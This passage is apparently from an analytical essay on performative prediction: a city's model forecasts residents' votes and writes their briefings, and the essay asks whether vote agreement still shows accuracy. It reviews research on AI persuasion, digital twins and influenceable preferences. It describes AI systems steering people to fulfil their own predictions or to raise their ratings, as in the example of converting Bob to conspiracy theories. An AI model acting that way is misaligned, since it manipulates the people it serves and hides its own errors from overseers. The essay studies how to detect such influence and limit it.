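With plain averaging, retraining removes the error even though the model trains on influenced votes, because the baseline still affects every result. Each round multiplies the forecast's distance from the 55% baseline by 0.6, and the baseline is the only stable forecast. But as the error shrinks, the agreement rate falls from 76% towards 55% if the city counts any forecast above 50% as a prediction of approval. A developer who watched only that rate would think retraining was damaging the model.

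A developer who minimised performative risk would forecast 100% and so would also miss the baseline. That forecast makes 82% of residents approve and has an average squared loss of 0.18, the lowest possible, compared with 0.2475 for a forecast of 55%.

With a moving baseline, the process stops after one round. The 76% forecast is perfectly calibrated and stable, but it is 21 points above residents' initial approval, and only because of an arbitrary first forecast. If the model had started at 30%, the forecast and approval would both have settled at 40%. An outside forecaster who still predicted 55% would also look wrong, because publishing that figure to the changed population would produce 63.4% approval.

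The usual checks also fail here. The first retraining lowered the forecast by 14 points and the second left it unchanged. Hardt's estimate of the feedback, the ratio of the second change to the first, is therefore zero, even though each prediction still has a weight of 0.6. The city cannot recover the original baseline by withholding the briefing from some residents now, because their views have already changed. It needs votes from before the first briefing, or from similar people who have not been exposed to the briefings or the neighbours' opinions.

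Leaning briefings allow two stable forecasts, 80% and 30%, and both are perfectly calibrated. The response jumps upwards at 50%, so there is a fixed point on each side. Both forecasts are 25 points from the baseline of 55%. A forecast of 55% is correct about the baseline but leads to 80% approval, so it looks 25 points too low. If the city retrains the model to fix this apparent error, it will replace the one forecast that was right about the experts' briefing.

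Personal forecasts could hide the effect completely. Suppose the model forecasts 80% for half the residents and 30% for the other half, for no good reason, and gives each half the matching briefing. Both forecasts come true, and 55% of the city approves, the same as under the baseline procedure. But the model has moved each half by 25 points and created a division between them.

Only experiments can show which of these is closest to real behaviour, because it depends on how strongly language models influence people's judgements and how long the effect lasts.

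### Which self should judge

The city treats the resident's vote after the briefing as authoritative. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine this choice in a general model of AI systems that serve people's preferences and can also change them. They describe a person by her cognitive state c, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. When the system takes action a in situation s, both the situation and the person may change, with probability

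T(s′, c′ | s, c, a).

Each cognitive state has its own reward function, which rates the system's actions. The same action can therefore get different ratings from the same person at different times, and the mathematics doesn't determine which rating should count.

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates them −100 the first time, but they turn him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates them +100 from then on. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, the total is positive from the third round. A system that maximizes only his final rating should convert him even if there is just one round. Bob endorses the result afterwards, though he would have been appalled by it before he was converted.

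Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such a system. Five of them correspond to different ways the city could decide whose judgement of the charge matters.

| Whose judgement counts | Weakness |
|---|---|
| The resident before the briefing | Entrenches views she might have had good reason to revise |
| The resident after the briefing | Rewards any influence that ends in approval |
| The resident as she would have become without the AI | Gives up any improvement the AI could have brought to her views |
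| One version of her that someone has picked as correct, as in coherent extrapolated volition | Someone has to justify the pick |
| Every version of her that could come about, each of which must do at least as well as if the AI did nothing | Often allows the AI to do nothing at all |

They found that all eight objectives either encourage undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Even relying on a person's earlier preferences doesn't prevent influence. In another of their examples, Derek wants to be a poet, so his assistant encourages him to become one, and he then hates the life.

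Unlike these systems, which score higher when the person approves, the city's model scores higher when she does what it predicted, even if that is to reject the charge. Its agreement rate is 80% with briefings that lean towards approval and 70% with briefings that lean towards rejection. Both are higher than the 55% it would get by predicting approval after a neutral briefing. As with squared loss, the model scores higher by making people more predictable, in whichever direction gives the larger majority.

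Carroll and colleagues also discuss what they call lock-in. Retraining a system on a person's current preferences may not undo the system's influence, because someone it has already changed may ask to stay that way. The moving baseline is a small example, because each new vote confirms the 76%.

Kanwal and Tran say that a system influences a person if her cognitive states develop differently from how they would have if the system had done nothing. Doing nothing is an awkward comparison for a briefing, since a resident who gets no briefing isn't informed. But they allow any reference policy that suits the setting. In education, for instance, they suggest comparing an AI system with a human tutor. For the city, the natural reference is the experts' briefing.

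Kanwal and Tran use that reference to fix a weakness in judging by the later self. Their reflective endorsement requirement is that a person looking back from her final preferences should not be too dissatisfied with what happened. Bob would pass this test after his conversion, so they add a requirement of bounded influence. It limits the distance between the person's expected preferences under the AI system and under the reference policy, with one limit for each moment and another for the sum over time.

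One can apply this to the illustrations by measuring the distance in percentage points of approval, with the original 55% as the reference. With plain averaging, the distances are 21, 12.6, 7.6 and so on, and their total never exceeds 52.5. The distance is 21 points every round with the moving baseline and 25 with leaning briefings. If the city set a total limit of 100 points, the moving baseline and leaning briefings would both exceed it in the fifth round, even though their forecasts had been perfectly calibrated since the second.

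This test detects what the agreement rate misses, but only because it uses the 55%, which the city has to measure without the model's help. Because the test compares averages, the city would have to apply it to each group separately to catch opposite shifts that cancel out. Kanwal and Tran leave the reference policy, the distance measure and the limits open, and say that each choice involves a value judgement. They also require that a system not increase factual errors in the beliefs behind people's preferences. That would rule out false claims in the briefing, but might still allow a one-sided selection of true ones.

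## How strongly language models move the judgements they predict

In the congestion-charge examples, leaning briefings moved approval by an invented 25 percentage points. Researchers have now run large experiments on both parts of the city's problem. Some measure how well a language model can predict a particular person's answer, and others measure how far a model can move that answer.

### Predicting one person's answers

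*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations of 1,052 American adults. An AI voice interviewer interviewed each of them for about two hours about their life and views. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a standard questionnaire on attitudes and circumstances, took a personality test and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated the survey, test and games. The researchers gave a language model each person's interview and asked it to answer as that person would.

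In the original 2024 version, according to Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, the simulations matched people's survey answers 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. Park and colleagues have since rerun the study with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. These are its results on 150 survey questions, with some simpler predictions for comparison:

| Source of the prediction | Share of answers correct |
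|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Model given only demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predicting the most common answer for everybody scores 59.3%, and the best simulation in the table scores 72.8%, which covers about two thirds of the distance from that baseline to 79.5%. This is a fairer measure than dividing 72.8 by 79.5, which gives 92%, because the baseline would score 75% by the same calculation.

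People's consistency with themselves isn't a strict upper limit on a model's accuracy either. Suppose someone gives one answer 70% of the time and the opposite answer 30%. Two of her answers will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but a model that always predicts her usual answer will be right 70% of the time.

Part of the accuracy comes from information people had already given the interviewer. The transcripts contained the answer to about one in ten of the survey questions and a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. A resident who has never thought about a congestion charge can't give an interviewer that kind of information. The interviews also didn't improve predictions of how people played the economic games, where none of the simulations did clearly better than guessing the average.

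### Digital twins and new questions

Companies now sell simulations of this kind as "digital twins". To let others test them, Toubia and colleagues published the answers of 2,058 Americans to 500 questions, which each person answered in about two and a half hours over four sessions. They built each twin by giving a model most of a person's answers, then had it predict the rest, which came from classic experiments on human judgement and a pricing survey.

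The twins predicted people's answers with 71.7% accuracy, counting near misses on a scale as partly correct. People reproduced their own answers with 81.7% accuracy, and random guessing scored 59.2%. Some of the twins' errors were large. When asked about a vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death but prevented a flu that killed 10% of those who caught it, about 45% of people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of their twins did.

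In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. They compared full digital twins with models given less information about the person.

| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
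| Over 500 of the person's answers | 74.8% | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| Random answers | 62.9% | 0.00 |

The correlation measures how well the model predicts which people will give higher answers than others, with 1 meaning a perfect linear match. The personal data did help by this measure, although 0.20 is weak and the correlation was even lower on political questions. The data made almost no difference to accuracy: a model given no information about a resident was almost as accurate as one given 500 of her answers.

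The twins' answers were also closer to the uninformed model's than to those of the people they were supposed to represent, with average gaps of 17.5% and 25.2% of the scale. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar problem with personality questionnaires, where models often kept their average error low by staying near typical scores.

In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) gave models 200 statements of a person's values from the World Values Survey and asked for that person's position on other questions. On questions with broadly grouped answers, GPT-4o was right 63.5% of the time, while always choosing the majority answer would have scored 65%. A simple statistical method that copied the most common answer among the respondents with the most similar values reached 73.7%. The statements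 therefore contained information about the person that GPT-4o had failed to use.

Newer results are better. When Park and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 both a person's interview and survey answers, its simulations agreed with that person 73% of the time and with an uninformed simulation 64% of the time. When it had only demographic facts, its simulations agreed with the uninformed simulation more often (75%) than with the person (61%).

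The newer model may explain some of the difference from Peng and colleagues' result, but they also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and saw little improvement. The questions probably matter too, since the General Social Survey asks about lasting attitudes and circumstances, while many of Peng and colleagues' questions ask for a reaction to something new. A resident's view of an unfamiliar charge seems closer to the second kind, so the city should expect accuracy closer to what Peng and colleagues found. Neither team asked people to deliberate before answering the survey, so their figures don't show how well models predict considered judgement.

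### Overestimating agreement

Errors that differ from person to person partly cancel out in a citywide average, but a shared bias does not. *People will agree what I think* tested four models from early 2024 on everyday dilemmas. The researchers told each model which option it had chosen, then asked how many people would agree. Claude 3 Opus estimated that 60% of people would choose to write a term paper alone when it was assigned that option, and 40% when it was assigned group work.

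All four models showed this bias in three of the four dilemmas, though usually less strongly than people do. Since the researchers assigned the choices, the experiment shows that a model's estimates follow whatever position it has been given, but not whether they also follow opinions acquired in training.

Comparisons with real people give more direct evidence of political bias. In Toubia and colleagues' data, about 45% of people supported more deportations, while 74% of the twins opposed them. Peng and colleagues' twins were more willing than their human counterparts to pay taxes for healthcare and more accepting of hiring by algorithm. But Park and colleagues found almost no overall political lean in their newest simulations, so this kind of bias is not inevitable.

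### How far a conversation moves opinions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied persuasion with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated the statement again. Compared with a control group, agreement moved by 8.3 points when the model was told simply to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 points when it was told to use facts and evidence.

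Some participants read a 200-word message from a model instead of talking to it. Conversations were more persuasive than the message, by 41% with GPT-4o and 52% with GPT-4.5, which implies that the message alone moved people by about 7 points. Of these results, this one is closest to the city's briefing, because residents read it and can't ask it questions.

How much a language model moves people's opinions depends heavily on the setting. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the most persuasive setup in the British experiments moved people by an estimated 16 points, and by 26 points if they had disagreed at the start. It also describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans discussed the 2024 presidential election with a model that supported one candidate. Support for that candidate rose by only 2–3 points, although PsyPost's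 *AI can change political opinions* gives a figure of nearly four.

In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift reached double digits. Voters had presumably thought much less about the measure than about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. A congestion charge is probably more like the measure, at least for residents who haven't taken a side.

Participants in Lin and colleagues' study knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). They may have been more guarded than residents reading a briefing they believe is neutral.

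### Comparison with human persuaders

A shift of 10 points is hard to interpret without knowing how large a shift a human persuader could have produced. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares models with several groups of human persuaders across four experiments and 18,978 conversations. In three experiments, people discussed British policy questions by text, typically for about 14 minutes. The control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

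| Persuader | Average shift in agreement |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers from a tournament of 1,154 amateurs | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | About 13 points |

The debaters had chosen the issues and been paid to research them, and they could earn bonuses for doing well. In the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations.

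An average shift on a scale doesn't show how many people changed sides, which is what matters for a vote. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human persuader. Many of those who changed sides may have moved only slightly, from one side of the scale's midpoint to the other.

The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to messages of human length, sent at human speed. This cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up.

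A briefing with twelve true points in favour of the charge and three against might therefore persuade people through its proportions alone.

A model can persuade people without much information about them. In the 2025 experiments, giving the models personal information, such as a participant's starting opinion and her reasons for it, increased persuasion by only 0.4 points on average. A model that predicts individual residents poorly could therefore still have a large effect on their votes.

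### How long the effect lasts

Three of these projects contacted people again later. The figures for the 2025 conversations with GPT-4o come from one of the British experiments.

| Conversations | Shift straight afterwards | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| US presidential election | 2–3 points | About a third after one month |
| GPT-4o on British issues, 2025 | About 10 points | 36–42% after one month |
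| AI against human experts, 2026 | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |
| Human persuaders, 2026 | 7.3 points | 0.4 points after 5–10 months |

The AI's remaining effect is 1.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' remaining effect is indistinguishable from zero.

The fourth experiment in the 2026 study measured behaviour instead of opinion, by asking people to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

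These results suggest that most of the influence from a single conversation fades, whereas the moving-baseline example assumed that people kept all of it and built on it. Repeated briefings, or neighbours who pass on what they have read, could still sustain the influence, but none of these experiments tested that.

The ratings taken straight after a short chat don't establish what people would think after careful reflection. The later ratings are a little closer to considered judgement, because people had months to think and hear other views. But nobody asked them to do so, and forgetting would also make the effect fade. The city's residents vote after a day. None of the follow-ups came that early, but the immediate ratings are probably a better guide to such a vote than those from ten months later.

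All of these models also had instructions to persuade. The figures therefore measure deliberate persuasion, and an ordinary briefing might change people's minds much less.

### Whether training on approval increases influence

Few cities would instruct a model to persuade their residents, so it matters whether ordinary training can have a similar effect. Training aimed directly at influence can make models more persuasive. In the 2025 project, the researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, which scores possible replies by how much it predicts each would change someone's belief. Choosing the highest-scoring of at least 12 replies at every turn made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive. For models that large companies had already trained extensively, the average gain was only 0.6 points.

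Developers more often train models on users' approval. In *PRISM-X* (2026), people ranked answers from several models and were slightly more likely to rank an answer first if it was sycophantic (odds ratio 1.18) or opinionated (1.07), where 1 would mean no effect. Training on such rankings might therefore lead a model to flatter its users and express more opinions, but neither would necessarily change people's views.

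People are also poor judges of what influences them. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), participants rated models as more persuasive when the models agreed with them, but changed their opinions more after talking to one that disagreed. This makes sense because people who already agree with a model have less room to change their opinions. Training a model on ratings of persuasiveness could therefore produce one that mostly confirms what users already think.

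The 2026 experiments provide some evidence for the opposite worry, that training a model on people's approval could make it more persuasive as a side effect. Limiting the AI to short, slow messages made it 4.2 points less persuasive, and also lowered people's ratings of how much they had learned by about 12 points and of their enjoyment by about 6. Giving people more information therefore seems to increase both approval and influence. The researchers didn't train a model on those ratings, so the side effect remains a conjecture.

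Developers' ordinary training can change how persuasive a model is. In a direct comparison in the 2025 experiments, two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points. OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial training on text, but outsiders could not see what it had changed.

### Prediction errors and persuasion on the same scale

Peng and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between a model's prediction error and its influence on opinion. A gap of 25.2% of the scale means that a twin's answer was typically about 25 points from the person's own on a scale from 0 to 100. An AI conversation moved opinions by about 13 points on average in the 2026 experiments, and a short written message moved them by about 7 in the 2025 ones. For a single resident, the model's error is therefore likely to be larger than the influence of its briefing.

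Averaged over the whole city, the briefing's effect and the prediction error may be similar in size. If a briefing pushes most people the same way, the average moves with them, whereas many of the individual prediction errors cancel. Peng and colleagues found that the twins' average answer missed the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, weighting all questions equally regardless of subject. If opinions about the charge had a standard deviation of 30 points, the error would be about 11 points, and a persuasive briefing could shift opinion enough to hide it.

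This comparison combines prediction studies of American participants with persuasion studies of British ones, and the studies also used different questions and models. It can't show whether the residents a model predicts worst are also the ones it moves most. That seems plausible, since people with weak opinions should be both harder to predict and easier to persuade. If so, the citywide averages understate how much the model's influence matters for the residents whose considered judgement the city knows least about.

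## When agreement is evidence of accuracy

Suppose residents read a briefing the model wrote, and 80% then vote on the congestion charge as the model predicted. The city wants to know how well the model predicted their baseline judgements, meaning the votes they would have cast after reading the experts' briefing instead. The simple mathematical model below is an original illustration, and it leaves out a good deal. Let a be the chance that the prediction matches a resident's baseline judgement. Let s be the chance that the model's briefing leads her to the predicted judgement, whatever her baseline judgement is.

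If the materials bring her over, she agrees with the prediction. If they don't, she votes as she would have after the experts' briefing and agrees with chance a. So

agreement rate = s + (1 − s)a.

If the materials have no effect, s is 0 and 80% agreement means 80% accuracy. But suppose s is 0.6 and the predictions are no better than a coin toss. Out of every 100 residents, the materials bring 60 to the predicted vote, and 20 of the other 40 match by luck. That is also 80%. Many other combinations give the same result:

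| Accuracy a | Influence s | Matches that would have happened anyway | Matches the briefing caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.33 | 70 | 10 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 50 | 30 |
| 20% | 0.75 | 20 | 60 |
| 0% | 0.8 | 0 | 80 |

The city can conclude that accuracy is at most 80%, because in this model the briefing can only add matches. If the city doesn't know s, it can't put a lower limit on accuracy, because even predictions that were wrong about every resident's baseline judgement could produce 80% agreement.

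Economists who study persuasion already measure something very like s. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences* (Jun and Lee, 2024) defines a forward and a backward persuasion rate. The forward rate is the share of people who take an action because of a message, among those who would not have taken it otherwise. The backward rate is the share of people who would not have acted without the message, among those who received it and acted. If the action is "voting as the model predicted", the forward rate is s and the backward rate is the share of matches that the briefing caused. In the third row of the table, the two rates are 60% and 37.5%.

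Jun and Lee also point out that a message can have a small average effect either because it is weak or because few people were left to persuade. The same applies to the city. Suppose the briefing raised agreement by 10 points. If the predictions were 50% accurate to begin with, s is 0.2. If they were 90% accurate, s is 1, because the briefing must have persuaded everyone who was left to persuade.

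### What a match is worth

The city may want to compare two hypotheses about its model, for example that a is 0.9 and that a is 0.5. The usual way to weigh the evidence is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* explains that, according to the law of likelihood, this ratio measures how strongly the evidence favours the first hypothesis over the second. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence favours neither.

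If s is 0, a match has a probability of 0.9 under the first hypothesis and 0.5 under the second, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.8. If s is 0.6, the probabilities are 0.96 and 0.8, and the ratio is 1.2. The combined ratio for several matches is the product of their individual ratios.

| Influence s | One match | Ten matches | One mismatch | Residents needed to reach about 100 to 1, if a is really 0.9 |
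|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 357 | 0.2 | 13 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 6 | 0.2 | 42 |
| 0.9 | 1.04 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 186 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | never happens | no number is enough |

If the city initially thought the two hypotheses were equally likely, ten matches would make it 99.7% confident in the better one when s is 0, and 86% confident when s is 0.6. When s is 1, its confidence would stay at 50%.

Unlike a match, a mismatch is equally strong evidence at any s below 1. It happens only if the materials fail to persuade the resident and the prediction was also wrong about her baseline judgement, so its probability is (1 − s)(1 − a). The factor 1 − s appears under both hypotheses and cancels, leaving a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, or 5 to 1 in favour of the worse hypothesis. But mismatches become rarer as s rises. With a at 0.5, the city would see 50 mismatches per 100 residents if s were 0 and only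 5 if s were 0.9.

Classical statisticians reject the law of likelihood, but they would reach a similar conclusion about the city by different reasoning. Mayo (2018), in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, argues that a claim has passed a good test only if the test would probably have exposed any flaws in it. Suppose the city claims that the model is better than a coin toss and will drop the claim if it sees a single mismatch among ten residents. If the model is in fact no better than a coin toss, a mismatch will appear 99.9% of the time when s is 0, 89% when s is 0.6 and 40% when s is 0.9. A mismatch never appears when s is 1, a case Mayo would call "bad evidence, no test".

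She distinguishes a poorly tested claim from an improbable one. Long before physicists had tested well for the Higgs particle, around 2012, they believed that it probably existed. In the same way, a high s means that the votes haven't tested the accuracy of the city's model, not that the model is probably inaccurate.

One of Mayo's examples is a cancer model whose developers at Duke University claimed it could predict which chemotherapy would work for a patient. More than 100 people signed up for trials based on it. A student warned that the developers had removed over half of the original samples, keeping only those that fitted the model best. When researchers at another cancer centre kept the training and test data separate, the predictions were no better than chance. One of the developers dismissed this result because the researchers had not used his method, which could hardly have revealed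 the problem. The Duke developers got the predictions to agree with the data by choosing which patients to count, whereas the city's model can produce such agreement by changing how residents vote.

### When influence differs or nobody knows it

So far, both hypotheses have had the same s. Suppose instead that the city is choosing between two models with different values of s. The first is 90% accurate and its briefings have no influence, so residents agree with it 90% of the time. The second is 50% accurate, but its briefings are persuasive, with an s of 0.9, so residents agree with it 95% of the time. A match now slightly favours the less accurate model, by a ratio of 1.06, and ten matches in a row favour it by 1.7. A mismatch favours the more accurate model by a ratio of 2. If the city kept the model with the higher agreement rate, it would keep the less accurate one.

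The city may also have only one model and not know how persuasive its briefing was. Suppose the city thinks the briefing was equally likely to have persuaded nobody or everybody, regardless of the model's accuracy. The table gives the likelihood ratio for 90% against 50% accuracy in that case, and in a less extreme case where s is equally likely to be 0 or 0.9.

| Matches | s is known to be 0 | s is 0 or 1 | s is 0 or 0.9 |
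|---|---|---|---|
| 4 out of 4 | 10.5 | 1.56 | 1.84 |
| 20 out of 20 | about 127,000 | 1.12 | 2.6 |
| 18 out of 20 | about 1,600 | about 1,600 | 1.6 |

In the column where s is 0 or 1, a perfect record of 20 is weaker evidence of accuracy than a perfect record of 4. Even a model that is 90% accurate would get 20 out of 20 only 12% of the time if it influenced no one. The perfect record is therefore mainly evidence that the briefing persuaded everybody, in which case the matches don't measure accuracy. Two mismatches would rule that out, and the other 18 matches would then count fully as evidence of accuracy.

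This result depends on influence being all or nothing. If s might be 0.9, a couple of mismatches don't rule out strong influence, because a coin-toss model would still miss about one resident in 20 at that level. So 18 matches out of 20 are also weak evidence of accuracy unless the city can rule out strong but imperfect influence.

### Where the simple model breaks down

The formula assumes that the briefing never drives anyone away from the prediction, but some residents may distrust an AI-written briefing and vote the other way. Suppose the predictions are 90% accurate and the briefing wins nobody over, but a fifth of the residents who would have matched their prediction switch sides out of annoyance. The agreement rate is then 72%, so it is no longer an upper limit on accuracy. A mismatch also becomes weaker evidence against accuracy, because it may come from resistance rather than a bad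 prediction. Its likelihood ratio rises from 0.2 to 0.47, while the ratio for a match stays at 1.8.

An average can hide people who move away from the prediction. Suppose the city somehow learned that 50% of residents would have matched the prediction under the experts' briefing and that 80% matched it under the model's. If nobody moved away, the model's briefing won over 30 of every 50 residents who would not have matched, or 60%. But it might have won over all 50 and driven off 20 of the other 50. The persuasion rate, the share won over among those who would not otherwise have matched, could be anywhere from 60% to 100%. *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) explains that the range remains because nobody can observe how the same person acts both with and without the message. If one assumes that messages never backfire, which Jun and Lee call the no-backlash condition,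 the range shrinks to its lowest value, here 60%.

Influence also varies by question. People change their minds more easily about a new proposal than about a presidential election, and the model probably knows less about their views on the new proposal too. Suppose the city asks each resident about one old controversy and one new one:

| Question | Accuracy a | Influence s | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
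| Old controversy | 90% | 0.1 | 91% |
| New proposal | 50% | 0.8 | 90% |
| Both together | 70% | 0.45 on average | 90.5% |

The agreement rates are nearly identical, although the model's predictions are highly informative on one question and uninformative on the other. Knowing the average influence, 0.45, would not be enough to correct the combined rate. If the city put that average into the formula, it would estimate an accuracy of 83%, when the true figure is 70%. The estimate is too high because the briefing can create a match only where the prediction would otherwise have been wrong, and most of those cases are on the new proposal, where s is high.

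Finally, the formula treats s as independent of what the model predicts, but some predictions are easier to fulfil than others. Suppose 55 of every 100 residents would approve of the charge under the baseline procedure. A briefing in favour wins over 80% of those who would have rejected it, and a briefing against wins over nobody. One model predicts correctly for 80% of the would-be approvers and 80% of the would-be rejecters:

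- It is right about 44 approvers and 36 rejecters, who vote as they would have anyway. That makes 80 matches.
- It wrongly predicts approval for 9 rejecters, and its favourable briefing wins over about 7 of them. The total is about 87.

Another model predicts approval for everyone. Its predictions match all 55 approvers, and the favourable briefing wins over 36 of the 45 rejecters, for a total of 91 matches. This model has the higher agreement rate even though it uses no information about any resident. Perdomo's observation that the lowest loss may come from steering applies here. A developer who tries several models and keeps the one with the best record would choose this one, even without intending to steer anyone.

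### Beliefs that nobody tests

Game theorists have studied beliefs that survive because nobody acts in a way that would test them. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) describes an equilibrium in which each player does what is best given her beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens while everyone keeps playing this way. Her beliefs about what would happen if someone acted differently may be wrong, but nothing she sees will contradict them.

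*Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* gives the example of a government that wrongly believes low inflation causes high unemployment. Because it cares more about jobs than prices, it keeps inflation high. Its beliefs about the effects of high inflation are accurate, but it never finds out what low inflation would do.

The city can be in the same position. It correctly believes that 80% of residents vote as predicted after reading the model's briefing, and it may also believe that they would have voted the same way after reading the experts' briefing. As long as the city uses only the model's briefing, the votes can't contradict the second belief.

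In *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) argue that a government that adopts a bad new policy because of a false belief will eventually discover the error from the results, while one that rejects a good policy because of a false belief has no results to learn from. A city that wrongly thought the two briefings were interchangeable would soon discover its mistake if it switched to the experts' version, but not if it decided that version was unnecessary.

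Occasional exceptions may not help either. In one of Fudenberg and Levine's examples, an international agency has two countries grant monopolies to a foreign investor, who puts one unit of money into each. Each investment is worth 3 in total to the country and the investor. Sometimes one country refuses, and the investor moves everything to the other. In the agency's records, a country without monopolies gets 0 and a country with them averages 3.3, so the agency concludes that monopolies are worth having. But if both countries refused together, the investor would still invest, and each investment would be worth 4.

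The records contain real exceptions, but in each of them only one country changed, which has different consequences from both changing. A city would have the same problem if it withheld the model's briefing from a single street. The residents would still hear the briefing's arguments from neighbours, so their votes would not show what the city would have thought without the briefing.

People can correct such beliefs by experimenting, if they have enough to gain. *Superstition and Rational Learning* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) argues that some false beliefs persist even among patient and rational people. Its example comes from the Code of Hammurabi, which settled some accusations by seeing who survived a leap into a river. In the simplified version in *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?*, a witness tells the truth because she believes that she will drown if she lies. She could find out that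 lying doesn't affect whether she drowns, but knowing this would help her only at her next trial, which may never come. Similarly, a city has little reason to pay for a test of its model if it plans a single vote on a single charge, but much more if it intends to use the model for every future decision.

The cases differ in that the government's belief about low inflation doesn't cause anything that happens under high inflation, while the city's model writes briefings that may help make its predictions come true. Even its correct predictions may therefore be correct because of the model.

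### Is endorsement itself the standard?

Some people will object that all this measures the wrong thing. The city asked what residents would endorse after informed reflection, and once residents had been informed and had reflected, 80% of them endorsed what the model had predicted they would. On this view, the model was right 80% of the time and there is nothing to correct for.

The objection is a serious one. A student's belief in a theorem is her own even if a teacher convinced her of it. If a resident approves of the charge after a day's thought, and still approves when she learns who wrote the briefing, it seems disrespectful to tell her that her real view is the one she would have formed by reading something else. It also isn't obvious why the experts' briefing should be the baseline. If the model's briefing were the baseline, the experts would be the ones with the influence. And if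 the model has better information about traffic than the experts do, the residents it persuades may have learned something. The formula counts them under s, together with any residents the model may have tricked.

If people construct their preferences while they reflect, as Kanwal and Tran argue, the objection is even stronger, because there may have been no earlier judgement for the model to get right.

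Much of this is correct. If the city only wants to know how residents will vote after reading these materials, 80% agreement means 80% accuracy, whatever s is. Similarly, a doctor who says "you will agree to this operation once I have explained it" is right if the patient agrees.

But this doesn't show that the doctor knew what the patient wanted. She might have got the patient to agree to a different operation by explaining that one instead. Similarly, suppose the city had a second model that made the opposite prediction for every resident and wrote its own briefings. If both models were 50% accurate about baseline judgements and had an s of 0.6, whichever one the city used would have an agreement rate of 80%. In either case, the residents would have endorsed the result after reflection. That endorsement can't be enough to show that a model understood a resident, because both models would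 then have understood her despite making opposite predictions.

This couldn't happen without any influence. When two models always make opposite predictions, one of them must be right about each baseline judgement, so their agreement rates add up to 100% when s is 0. If both models have the same s, the rates add up to 1 + s, which is 160% here, and the extra 60 points come from the briefings.

The agreement rate is direct evidence of how people respond to these materials. It is evidence of what they would have concluded from other materials only to the extent that s is small or known. If the city makes the model's briefing the baseline, it still can't check what residents would have concluded from the experts' briefing. To predict the result of a vote it will hold with the model's briefing, the city only needs to know how residents respond to that briefing. It also needs to know what they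 would have concluded from other materials if it wants to skip the vote because the model can already predict what residents think, or to say that they would have reached this view anyway.

This reply applies whether or not the model's influence was good for the residents. If an excellent explanation and a misleading one had the same s, they would weaken the evidence about the baseline equally.

### Conditions that restore the evidence

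Agreement is good evidence of accuracy about the baseline if the materials are independent of the prediction. In the simplest case, residents read the baseline materials, so s is 0 and the agreement rate equals a. Materials written by a copy of the same model would not be independent, even if the copy never saw the prediction, because it would share the model's biases.

If everyone reads the same briefing, even a biased one, the differences between residents can still be informative. Suppose 90% of the residents predicted to approve the charge approve it, as do 40% of those predicted to reject it. The briefing's general lean can't explain the 50-point gap, because both groups read the same text. The model's predictions must have reflected some real difference between the groups. But that may be a difference in whether this briefing would persuade them, not in what they would have thought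 after reading the experts' version.

A known upper limit on s also helps. Solving the formula for a gives a = (agreement rate − s)/(1 − s), and putting in the largest possible s gives the lowest possible accuracy:

| Largest possible s | Lowest accuracy if 80% agree | Lowest accuracy if 95% agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 78% | 94% |
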